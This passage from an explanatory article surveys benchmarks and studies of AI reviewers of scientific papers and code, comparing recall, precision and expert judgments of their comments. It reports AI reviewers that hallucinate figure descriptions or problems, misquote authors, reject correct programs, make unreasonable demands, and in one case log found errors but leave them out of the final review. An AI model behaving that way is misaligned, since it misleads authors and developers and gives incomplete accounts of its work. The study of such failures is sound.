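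OpenAIReview also writes more comments, averaging 22 per paper with GPT-5.5 on a separate set of weaker conference papers, compared with 7 for the single prompt. But its higher recall came almost entirely from errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. It caught 47.3% of small changes to equations, such as a flipped sign, while the single prompt caught 45.8%.

Two other tools did much worse. Reviewer3 caught 26.5% of the errors, and an open-source tool called 'coarse caught 20.7% with its best model. The researchers say this is because both tools select the 5 to 10 most important comments instead of listing everything. A corrupted copy contained about 15 planted errors on average, so a tool that made ten comments, each on a different planted error, would still catch only two-thirds of them, which makes recall a poor measure of a tool meant to be selective. A short list may not fully explain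 the result for 'coarse, though, since with the same model it averaged 18 comments on papers without planted errors.

Pooling the output of several models raises recall further. Together, six models running under OpenAIReview caught 83.3% of the errors, 11.7 points more than GPT-5.5 alone. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 errors, while the best one caught 71. Using different models seems to have mattered more than rerunning the same ones. When Litvak ran each model three times, the extra runs found nothing new, unlike the repeated readings in Dong's experiment with Python functions.

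A pooled list is long, however. The eleven systems in Litvak's table made 3,641 findings, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. Pooling just a few systems would provide most of the gain, but the pool would also include their false alarms, which neither study counted. Someone would have to check the pooled comments, as *PRISM* does.

Pooling also can't help with errors that every system misses. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of the study's preregistration (a plan recorded in advance) and a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about these, because without them a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported the most flattering one.

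### Errors found and then left out

A system may also find an error and then leave it out of the review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review round of AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The system examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it.

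To test the system, the researchers planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, with each error in its own copy of a paper. They named this benchmark SPECS, after the five stages. A single prompt caught 43% of the errors, and the full system caught 64%.

For four of the five kinds of error, the final review caught more than the stage designed for that kind. The exception was significance, where the stage caught 82 of the 154 errors (53%) and the final review caught 69 (45%), so the system must have dropped at least 13 errors it had already found.

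Some of the planted errors may not have belonged in a review. Two people independently inspected seven of the planted significance errors and agreed that only three were serious enough to include. Leaving out the others would improve a review but lower its score.

The system in *ProReviewer* (2026) also recorded some errors in its working log but left them out of its final review, so they counted as missed. It caught 27% of the errors in 115 papers, more than any other system tested. The omitted errors are more direct evidence than the comparison by Saunders and colleagues that a critic can detect more than it reports.

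Prompts also affect how many errors a model finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open models on 145 planted errors. Alharbi left the evidence contradicting each error in the paper so that a reader could detect it. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to check the paper's statements against its results, tables and figures.

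In the same experiment, half of the reviews that the models wrote from the text alone included hallucinated descriptions of figures the models had never received.

### Estimating precision

Most false alarms are harder to recognise than an invented figure. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, SPECS, FLAWS and Litvak's test do not measure precision, because nobody checked whether the comments about unaltered passages were correct.

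Many of those comments could be right. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. The researchers reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60%.

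These figures measure both sides of the trade-off, but on different papers, and the researchers were judging their own tool. They also chose the 60 papers because the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake in each. The checker looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and a second model removes doubtful reports, so a general AI reviewer would probably be less precise.

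Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured recall and false alarms on the same papers. They planted 357 errors of varying severity in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also gave each AI reviewer a clean copy of every paper. Language models and mathematical software judged the objections to the clean copies. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of these objections were clearly false.

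That is a lenient measure of false alarms. A language model first set aside objections that were tentative or open to interpretation, and the researchers did not count ambiguous verdicts as false. A reviewer could therefore make many weak or trivial comments and still have a low false-alarm rate. Objections about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. But the software that judged these objections came from Skepthical, a reviewer that the researchers had built and were also testing.

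One comparison shows recall rising without more false alarms. GPT-5.5 reviewed the machine learning papers once with a one-sentence prompt and once with 978 lines of instructions:

| | One-sentence prompt | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Objections to clean copies | 131 | 69 |
| False objections | 12 | 9 |
| Share of objections that were false | 9% | 13% |

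The last row shows that GPT-5.5 was less precise with the detailed instructions. A larger share of its comments were wrong because it made fewer general comments, which were rarely wrong. But it caught more of the planted errors and made slightly fewer false objections in total, so most readers would probably prefer these reviews unless they valued the general comments.

The same change was less favourable for Claude Opus 4.7 on the astrophysics papers. Its recall rose from 36.7% to 53.3%, but the share of its objections that were false also rose, from 1.0% to 5.2%.

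### Precision on naturally flawed papers

*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used real errors instead of planted ones, taken from papers that their authors had withdrawn from an online archive with a note explaining what was wrong. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. OpenAI's o3 identified the error described in the note in 48.2% of 245 papers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39.2%.

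To estimate precision, Zhang and Abernethy had two LLM judges, o3 and a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether each reported problem was real. The judges disagreed widely:

| Reports written by | Average precision according to Gemini | Average precision according to o3 | Counting only problems both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.7% | 39.7% | 35.2% |
| o3 | 55.0% | 36.9% | 29.5% |

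Gemini's precision could be 40% or 71% depending on which judge is right, and there is no way to tell without expert labels. Gemini was the more lenient judge, and it sometimes matched a report to the author's note on weak evidence. For example, when a report concerned an unnumbered equation and the note mentioned equation 13, it rated the two "extremely likely" to be the same.

The ranking by precision is more dependable than the exact values, because both judges rated Gemini as more precise than o3. Gemini reported an average of 3.3 problems per paper and o3 reported 4.8. o3 named more of the authors' errors but was less precise, so the trade-off also appears with natural errors.

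### Are planted errors like real ones?

Some planted errors are not real errors. A researcher on *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* checked 40 of them and judged 33 valid, 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous. One edit was supposed to change the size of a number but produced the garbled "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". If the sample is representative and the best system caught none of the invalid or ambiguous errors, its recall on the valid ones would be about 87% instead of 71.6%. But a garbled number is easy to notice, so the system may well have caught some of the invalid or ambiguous errors too.

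Other planted errors are real but trivial. In the SPECS audit, two people inspected 35 planted errors, including the seven about significance. They agreed that 22 belonged in a review and 9 were too minor, and they disagreed about the other 4. A critic that reports every nitpick can therefore score better on such a benchmark than one with good judgment. The FLAWS errors did better in a similar check, where people judged 110 of 118 to be valid scientific errors.

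Even valid planted errors may occur in different proportions from natural ones. Litvak spread the errors evenly across categories because nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. If missing information is a common flaw in psychology, a system that caught 71 of Litvak's errors might catch a much smaller share of natural ones.

Language models also wrote most of these errors, which may make them easy for other language models to notice. For example, GPT-5.4 planted the SPECS errors, and GPT-5 reviewed the papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the same Gemini model wrote the errors and judged whether the reviews caught them. The researchers acknowledge that their figures may overstate recall for the errors that human experts care about most.

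FLAWS has a safeguard against this, but the safeguard creates another distortion. The model that planted an error also had to search the altered paper for it, and the researchers discarded the error if the model found it. Only about 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote survived this and the other checks. GPT-5 caught 44.0% of the errors Gemini wrote but only 30.9% of its own, which is unsurprising because the researchers had already removed the ones it could find. Recall on planted errors therefore depends partly on how many easy errors the researchers discard.

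## Code review benchmarks

Most code review benchmarks take their reference lists from software projects' public records of what reviewers asked programmers to change, so the flaws are ones that programmers really made. The records also include pull requests that reviewers didn't object to, and a tool that comments on one of these has probably raised a false alarm. This lets a benchmark count false alarms as well as missed flaws, which most tests with planted errors can't do. But reviewers overlook some real flaws, and reporting one of those lowers a tool's measured precision.

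Benchmarks can also use bugs found after code review. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) traces each of 584 known bugs back to the pull request that introduced it, so it tests tools on flaws that human reviewers let through.

### False alarms on clean pull requests

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Most of the models are old, because the benchmark first appeared in September 2025. Human reviewers had asked for changes in half of the pull requests, with an average of 1.9 requests each. The other half were "clean", meaning that reviewers had asked for no changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the requests from the review discussions, and graduate students checked them. The researchers also searched automatically for pull requests with bugs that reviewers had missed and someone fixed later, and removed those they found. They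 chose clean pull requests of about the same size as the others so that a tool couldn't identify them by length. Every comment on a clean pull request counts as a false alarm.

These are the averages for five tools, each run with two or three models:

| Tool | How it works | Precision | Recall | False alarms per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Review | Detailed prompt with a fixed report format | 15.4% | 24.1% | 1.3 |
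| LLM-Review | Simple prompt | 9.2% | 20.4% | 1.9 |
| SWR-Agent | The model can explore the whole project | 9.1% | 20.9% | 2.0 |
| CR-Agent | Two agents discuss the change | 6.2% | 18.1% | 2.6 |
| Hybrid-Review | Simple prompt plus warnings from a conventional code checker | 2.8% | 20.0% | 6.2 |

Four of the five had an average precision below 10%. Hybrid-Review with the model DeepSeek-R1 was the noisiest combination, with 7.6 false alarms per pull request and a recall of 28.4%. PR-Review with the same model had only 1.4 false alarms per pull request, and its recall was almost as high, at 25.5%.

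Based on the paper's figures, the best combination, PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro, made about 670 comments on the 500 pull requests that needed changes and about 650 on the 500 clean ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Its precision was about 33% on the pull requests that needed changes, but its comments on the clean ones lowered its overall precision to 16.7%.

The tool averaged about 1.3 comments on pull requests with one listed flaw and only 1.5 on those with five or more. Its recall dropped from 38% to 9%, but its precision did not fall. A tool that writes one or two comments regardless of the code's quality will miss most of the flaws in bad code and still object to good code.

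Zeng and colleagues inspected 100 of this combination's false alarms about how the code behaves. In 48, the tool had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it warned that a line would crash if a variable had the wrong type, although the same change created that variable with the right type. In another 17, the tool treated a large edit as risky in itself. A further 16 were too vague to act on, and in 13 the tool did not account for the project's conventions. The vague comments are closer to nitpicks than to hallucinated problems, but the benchmark counts them all the same way. None of the named categories covers real flaws that the human reviewers had missed. This is surprising, because other researchers have found many such flaws among unmatched comments.

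### Repeated reviews and newer tools

Zeng and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, review each pull request ten times. A further call to the model merged the ten reports and discarded points that looked wrong. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. The reported F1 score implies a precision of about 17%, the same as for a single review, so the additional comments left after filtering were about as reliable as the original ones. False alarms rose from 0.65 to about 1.4 per pull request.

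A stronger model can have a similar effect. With PR-Review, GPT-5 found about 55% more flaws than Gemini 2.5 Pro (35.9% recall compared with 23.2%), but its precision was two percentage points lower (14.7% compared with 16.7%).

Models from 2026 still face the trade-off, though. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares a review tool of that name with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a different set of pull requests:

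| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |
| OpenCodeReview with various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |

The newer Opus model was more precise than the older one but found fewer flaws. It was also cautious in Kong and colleagues' test of proof verifiers. OpenCodeReview filters its own comments but discards one only if the code change directly contradicts it. Its developers chose this rule to protect correct comments that depend on code elsewhere in the project. In the developers' own tests, OpenCodeReview clearly outperformed Opus 4.8, but a user who wants the highest recall would still have to accept a noisier system.

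### Ranking models by severity

In June 2026, Kumar and colleagues compared five models on 100 small code changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests, and showed that taking severity into account can change a ranking. On plain F1, Claude Haiku 4.5 led with 0.365, followed by the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.343), GPT-5.4 mini (0.326), Minimax M2.7 (0.322) and GLM-5 Turbo (0.310).

When Kumar and colleagues gave severe flaws more weight, the order of the two Claude models reversed:

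| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.486 | 0.558 |
| Recall | 0.293 | 0.248 |
| Plain F1 | 0.365 | 0.343 |
| Severity-weighted F1 | 0.485 | 0.543 |

The paper reports weighted scores only for these two models, so weighting could also have changed the order of the other three. Sonnet may have found more of the severe bugs, or the weighting may have rewarded its higher precision. Either way, the paper's main claim that the smaller model is the better reviewer depends on treating a missing input check and a security hole as equally important.

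In the same comparison, Haiku's F1 was 0.847 on planted bugs but only 0.066 on real pull requests. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the changes, since the median was 5 lines in the planted set and 117 in the real one. But the real set's reference list of flaws was also poor, because a program had treated the lines that each bug fix changed as the locations of flaws, and a fix often changes lines that were never wrong.

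The same two models did much better on the 50 real pull requests that Zhang and colleagues also used, for which people had listed 136 issues. Haiku's F1 was 0.364 and Sonnet's was 0.271. Haiku made about twice as many comments as Sonnet, with only slightly lower precision. Of Haiku's 172 comments, 56 were correct (33%), compared with 30 of Sonnet's 85 (35%).

### Correct programs that models reject

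A pull request that seems clean may contain an unnoticed bug. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) avoids most of this uncertainty by using short programming exercises with known solutions. Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 exercises, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the program met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a repair if the answer was no.

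The results below are for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises:

| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
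| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Every model rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer buggy ones with the most elaborate prompt than with the simplest. GPT-4o caught only 4 more bugs but rejected 77 more correct programs. On MBPP, a set of more basic exercises, its rejection rate for correct programs rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Adding only a request for an explanation did not always make models reject more correct programs. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer on HumanEval.

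The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have made the models' verdicts harsher, but apparently the request for one did. The third prompt gave instructions only for a negative answer, which may have suggested that one was expected.

Most of the false rejections cited hallucinated problems. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations by their main complaint. In 48% the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, usually without an example to show it. In 14% it added a requirement that wasn't in the task, and in 12% it misread the task. In another 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where "at most" was needed. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

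These rates shouldn't be applied to current models. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and even the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is several versions old. The newer auditors in Dong's experiment rejected far fewer correct functions in a single reading, but they accepted most of the defective ones. Some rejections may also have been fair, if a short task description didn't specify the correct behaviour.

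### Fewer reports and more defects

All of these tests compare different models or prompts, so it is hard to tell whether a critic finds more because it is better or because it reports more. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison in which these two explanations predict opposite results. They modelled defects on 3,595 real bug fixes and planted them in the interfaces of 20 web applications. An agent sees only screenshots. It can click, type and scroll up to 300 times, and it files a report whenever it detects an apparent defect.

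The researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5 in two harnesses, the software that passes screenshots to a model and carries out its actions. One was Claude Code, which has its own planning and memory. The other was a simple harness that kept three recent screenshots, some notes and a list of visited pages.

| | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | Simple harness with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 237 | 383 |
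| Planted defects found (of 95) | 72.6% | 42.1% |
| Reports matching a planted defect | 31.2% | 11.0% |
| Defects seen on screen | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Triggered defects recognised | 87.3% | 61.5% |

Claude Code filed 146 fewer reports and had higher recall and precision. The last row accounts for most of the gain. To find a defect, an agent has to reach the right screen, trigger the fault, and notice that the result is wrong. In Claude Code, Opus was a little better at the first two steps and much better at the third.

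Some failures to recognize a flaw are blatant. One agent typed 421 into a Roman numeral converter, got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter "works normally". Another saw that a dialog stayed open after an item was created, and assumed that the designers wanted users to create several at once. An agent that makes such mistakes won't improve by reporting more of what it sees.

The better harness did not help every model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 24.2% of the defects with Claude Code and 27.4% with the simple harness, although its precision was slightly higher with Claude Code. GLM-5.3-Flash found somewhat more defects with Claude Code, but its precision was lower. The result for Opus shows that a critic can find more defects and be more precise at the same time, but this depends on how well the model and the harness work together.

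The precision figures are too low because the applications already had bugs before others were planted, and reports of those bugs counted as false. Wang and colleagues audited 20 unmatched reports from each of five agents by replaying the agent's actions and reading the source code. For Claude Code with Opus, 11 of the 20 described real defects. If that share held for all its unmatched reports, its precision would be about 69% instead of 31%, though a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error. The count was 8 of 20 for Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and between 1 and 4 for each of three weaker models in the simple harness.

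The audit did not include Opus in the simple harness, so nobody knows how many of its roughly 341 unmatched reports described real defects. Still, the two Claude Code agents had the highest measured precision of the five and the most real defects among their unmatched reports, so scoring against the planted list may have understated their lead over the other three.

### Reviews of agent instruction files

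Recall can fall much further when the reference list consists of human judgments about text. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. No compiler or test can check these files, so only a reviewer can stop a bad instruction. The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised in 446 pull requests, then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full project.

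OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. For comparison, Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark of ordinary code review on which single tools reached 20–32%.

The AI reviewers did best on outdated facts and commands that wouldn't run, but caught only about 4–7% of these problems. They raised none of the 38 concerns about files or practices that had never existed in the project, and one of the 146 about instructions too trivial to include. In one case, a human reviewer pointed out that an instruction mentioned a folder that didn't exist, while OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure.

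Part of the gap arises because some of the tools wrote short reviews. About a third of Codex's were under 600 characters. The scoring was also strict, since two human judges gave credit only if they could quote a passage that raised the same concern in the same direction. Many of the concerns are requests rather than errors. The largest category is missing content, with 648 concerns, and reviewers of the same file could reasonably ask for different additions. A second human reviewer would probably also miss many of them, just as most of the flaws that humans found in *PRISM* were each found by only one reviewer.

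Where the outcome was known, the programmers had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one tool raised. This suggests that the missed concerns weren't just matters of taste.

The study doesn't measure precision, but it includes examples of false objections, one of which is doubtful. Codex and Claude Code both told a programmer that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, while the human reviewer had confirmed that it was Java 21. Yang and colleagues call this a fabrication by both tools, but Oracle released Java 25 with long-term support in September 2025. The tools were probably right when they ran, but wrong as of the date of the pull request. Judging comments against old reviews can therefore make a true comment look like a false alarm.

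### Automatic scores and developers' judgments

Most of these results rely on LLM judges to match comments to listed flaws. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores agree with developers' judgements. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, contains 2,269 reviews that went through several rounds of comments and corrections. Four senior developers read a tenth of the AI comments and marked which listed flaws the comments had caught. The researchers measured agreement using a weighted kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

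| Scoring method | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with the human comment (ROUGE-L and BLEU-4) | 0.21–0.27 |
| LLM judge gives a quality score | 0.55–0.60 |
| LLM judge decides whether each listed flaw was caught | 0.67–0.73 |

Zeng and colleagues had found the same order when three experts chose the better of two reviews. Scores based on hits and false alarms matched the experts' choices about as well as the experts' choices matched each other. Word overlap matched the experts' choices less often than chance, because it gave higher scores to short, chatty comments that sounded like a human reviewer but did not identify the flaw.

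In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on 96.9% of 2,143 reports about vulnerable code. Both models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than a judge's agreement with developers.

If developers agree with a judge about which comments are hits, that supports the recall figures more than the precision figures, because it doesn't show whether the unmatched comments are true. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 papers and recommends scoring against several references instead of one, which would leave fewer valid comments unmatched.

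Scores are also much higher on MCR-Bench than on SWR-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall, 63.0%, with a precision of 57.9%, and GPT-5.2 had a recall of 56.1% and a precision of 62.2%. The scores are higher partly because the task is easier. The models are given the earlier discussion, in which human reviewers have often already named the flaws, and they get credit for repeating one that is still open. The discussion also leads to a new kind of false alarm, in which a model reports a flaw that the programmer has already fixed. When Zheng and colleagues sorted the models' false alarms by cause, these made up 32.5%. A further 27.8% came from "over-reviewing", in which a model presented an optional suggestion or a speculative worry as a defect.

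The seven models generally caught severe flaws somewhat more often than trivial ones. Their average recall was about 52% for both major and critical flaws and 40% for trivial ones, but only 42% for flaws serious enough to block the change. Plain recall, which ignores severity, may therefore slightly understate how much of the potential harm these models catch, though on average they still missed nearly half of the critical flaws.

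## Expert judgments of individual objections

Only someone who understands the work can tell whether a comment on it is true, since a list of known flaws can only show whether the comment matches one of them. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists judge whether comments were true in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 comments by human and AI reviewers.

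The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences, and the researchers matched each one with a scientist from its subfield. The human comments came from the journals' published first-round reviews. Three AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the same early version of each manuscript and could open its supplementary files and code. They could search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites so the models couldn't look up the human reviews. The models are about a year old now. The rating forms identified the AI reviews, so a scientist's opinion of AI may have influenced some ratings.

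### Three questions about each comment

The scientists answered up to three questions about each comment:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? If any aspect is wrong or unclear, the comment counts as incorrect and the rating stops.
2. Is it significant? A significant comment would help improve the paper. A marginally significant one, such as a note about a typo, wouldn't help much but can stay in the review. If the review would be better without the comment, it is "not significant" and the rating stops.
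3. Does the comment give enough evidence or reasoning to support its point?

A comment is "fully positive" if it is correct, significant at the highest level and well supported.

This sequence separates hallucinated problems, which fail the first question, from nitpicks, which pass the first and fail the second. However, some comments fail the first question for other reasons. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a 2022 physics paper by citing a study from 2024. The scientist thought the criticism was fine but marked it incorrect because the authors couldn't have known about the later study.

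### More errors but fewer nitpicks

For each paper, the scientist also chose the best and worst human reviewers. On average, 92.3% of the best human reviewer's comments were correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 79.1% for the worst human reviewer.

The AI reviewers did better on significance. On a scale from 0 to 2, their correct comments averaged 1.53 to 1.61, compared with 1.39 for the top-rated human. The share of fully positive comments was 60.0% for GPT-5.2, 53.1% for Claude, 50.2% for Gemini and 48.2% for the top-rated human. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human was statistically significant.

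Those averages give each paper equal weight. The next table pools all the ratings instead, which changes the figures slightly but shows where the comments failed:

| Reviewer | Incorrect | Correct but not significant | Marginally significant | Significant | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 6.4% | 14.6% | 29.0% | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| Lowest-rated human | 14.0% | 27.9% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
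| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 6.8% | 21.3% | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.4% | 7.4% | 22.3% | 54.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 17.4% | 5.7% | 22.8% | 54.1% | 51.3% |

For the top-rated human and each of the AI reviewers, 20% to 23% of comments were spurious, meaning either incorrect or nitpicks. Most of the human's spurious comments were nitpicks, while most of the AI reviewers' were incorrect, a difference that a combined count would not show.

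A comment was fully positive if it was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 had a higher share of fully positive comments than the top-rated human, although it was wrong about twice as often. For the top-rated human, 93.6% of comments were correct, 53.5% of those were significant, and 95.4% of those had enough evidence, so 47.8% of all comments passed all three tests. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 86.9%, 67.7% and 99.6%, so 58.6% passed. GPT-5.2 was about 7 percentage points lower on correctness but 14 points higher on significance.

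Whether GPT-5.2 is a better reviewer than the top-rated human depends on how much harm an incorrect comment does. The fully positive rate treats incorrect and trivial comments the same, although an incorrect comment may lead authors to repeat a sound experiment. Per 100 comments, GPT-5.2 made about 11 more fully positive comments than the top-rated human and 7 more incorrect ones. If only these two kinds of comment count, the human is the better reviewer when an incorrect comment does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a fully positive one does good. That threshold is about 0.8 for Claude and 0.3 for Gemini.

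### The limit of five comments

The AI reviewers could make at most five comments per paper, which is the study's main limitation for examining the trade-off between missed flaws and spurious comments. They were told to include only significant issues, put the most important first, and make no comments if they found nothing significant. They averaged 4.2 comments, while the human reviewers, who had no such limit, averaged 8.8.

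The limit probably helped AI on the share of good comments, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. A human reviewer who makes five serious objections and then lists six typos has a lower percentage of good comments than one who stops after the objections, but the longer review is no worse for the authors. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings in total and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author who wanted as many good comments as possible would have done better with the top-rated human.

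The scientists also rated whole AI reviews less favourably than one would expect from the percentages. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, Claude's in 32.1% and Gemini's in 30.3%. They may have valued the larger number of good comments in the human reviews, or given the AI reviewers' errors more weight than those errors have in the fully positive rate.

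The study therefore tests short critiques that contain only what the critic considers most important. It can't show how many false alarms the same models would raise if asked to list every flaw they could find, which is the task in most of the tests with planted errors.

### How often the scientists disagreed

Two scientists independently rated all 908 comments on 27 of the papers. They agreed on whether a comment was correct 85.8% of the time, but most comments were correct, so two raters who rarely objected to anything would also agree most of the time.

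The two scientists agreed much less about which comments were incorrect. Both rejected 36 comments, and they split on another 129. When one scientist called a comment incorrect, the other agreed about 36% of the time. The share of incorrect comments is 4% if both scientists must reject a comment and 18% if one is enough. The strict wording of the first question probably caused some of the disagreement, because a comment had to fail if there was even slight doubt about it.

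The scientists agreed even less about significance, giving the same rating to 59.9% of the 743 comments that both considered correct. OpenAI's contractors likewise agreed less about nitpicks than about known bugs. The scientists, however, were specialists rating papers in their own subfields, so more expertise evidently doesn't eliminate disagreement about how much a flaw matters.

This is a problem for any severity-weighted score, which depends on each flaw's weight being correct. In a review with four correct comments, moving one from "significant" to "marginally significant" lowers the average by 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 2, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human. Random disagreement mostly averages out over 82 papers, so that gap is fairly reliable, but a weighted score for a single review is not. A small difference between two critics' weighted scores could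 also disappear if someone else assigned the weights.

### Comments that no human raised

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to match the AI comments with the human ones. They estimate that 26% of the AI comments had no human counterpart (95% confidence interval 16% to 35%). The scientists rated 81.8% of these unmatched comments as correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI comments that a human had also raised. The difference was not statistically significant.

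In this study, whether an AI comment matched a human review was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. A benchmark that uses human reviews as its reference list would therefore penalise correct unmatched comments and accept all matched ones, including the roughly one in six that the scientists rejected. Matching was slightly more informative about importance, since 63.5% of the correct matched comments were highly significant, compared with 57.6% of the correct unmatched ones.

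One of the most serious unmatched comments concerned a wireless health-monitoring patch. The paper claimed that the patch took 800 measurements per second. Gemini opened the submitted code and found a half-second pause after each measurement, which limits the patch to about two per second. The scientist wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code, and that the paper's core data would be wrong if the study had used this code.

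Although the AI reviewers made fewer comments than the humans, a single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms in a given human review, close to the 26% raised by a second human reviewer. The three AI reviewers together raised 46%. Each additional AI reviewer added less than an additional human would, because the AI reviewers often made the same point. Among all pairs of comments from two different AI reviewers, about 21% made the same criticism, compared with 3% for two humans. On a paper about simulating molecules, for example, all three AI reviewers objected to a comparison between a model trained on 133 examples and a rival trained on 133,500.

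### Common faults in the AI comments

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 free-form remarks from the scientists about the AI reviewers' weaknesses into categories. The most common complaint, made in 54 remarks, was that the AI didn't know what is normal in the field. GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps this material internal and nobody expects authors to release it. Claude called the models in an ecology paper weak because they explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity. An ecologist answered that 36% is impressive.

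In another 46 remarks, scientists said that a comment was too harsh or demanded something unreasonable. For example, Claude objected that a study of brain disorders relied on maps of gene activity from healthy brains. The scientist agreed with the facts but said the authors could do nothing about it. Claude had presented the limitation as a threat to the paper's validity, while a human reviewer might have asked the authors to mention it.

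In 37 remarks, the scientists said that the paper already contained what the AI claimed was missing. Claude wrote that a study of future air pollution in China ignored that climate models are known to underestimate fine particles. The paper has an equation that corrects for this and several lines describing the correction. Kim and colleagues suspect that the AI reviewers lose such details when they have to summarise long papers and many files to fit them into working memory.

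Sixteen remarks were about nitpicking. In one case, GPT-5.2 turned what seems to have been a typo in a figure caption (1000 instead of 100) into a full criticism, and the scientist replied that pointing out the typo would have been enough. Another 9 remarks were about small mismatches between a paper and its code that the AI had exaggerated. Fabrication was rarer, with 5 remarks about misquotation and similar faults, including one about Gemini misquoting an author and then attacking the misquotation.

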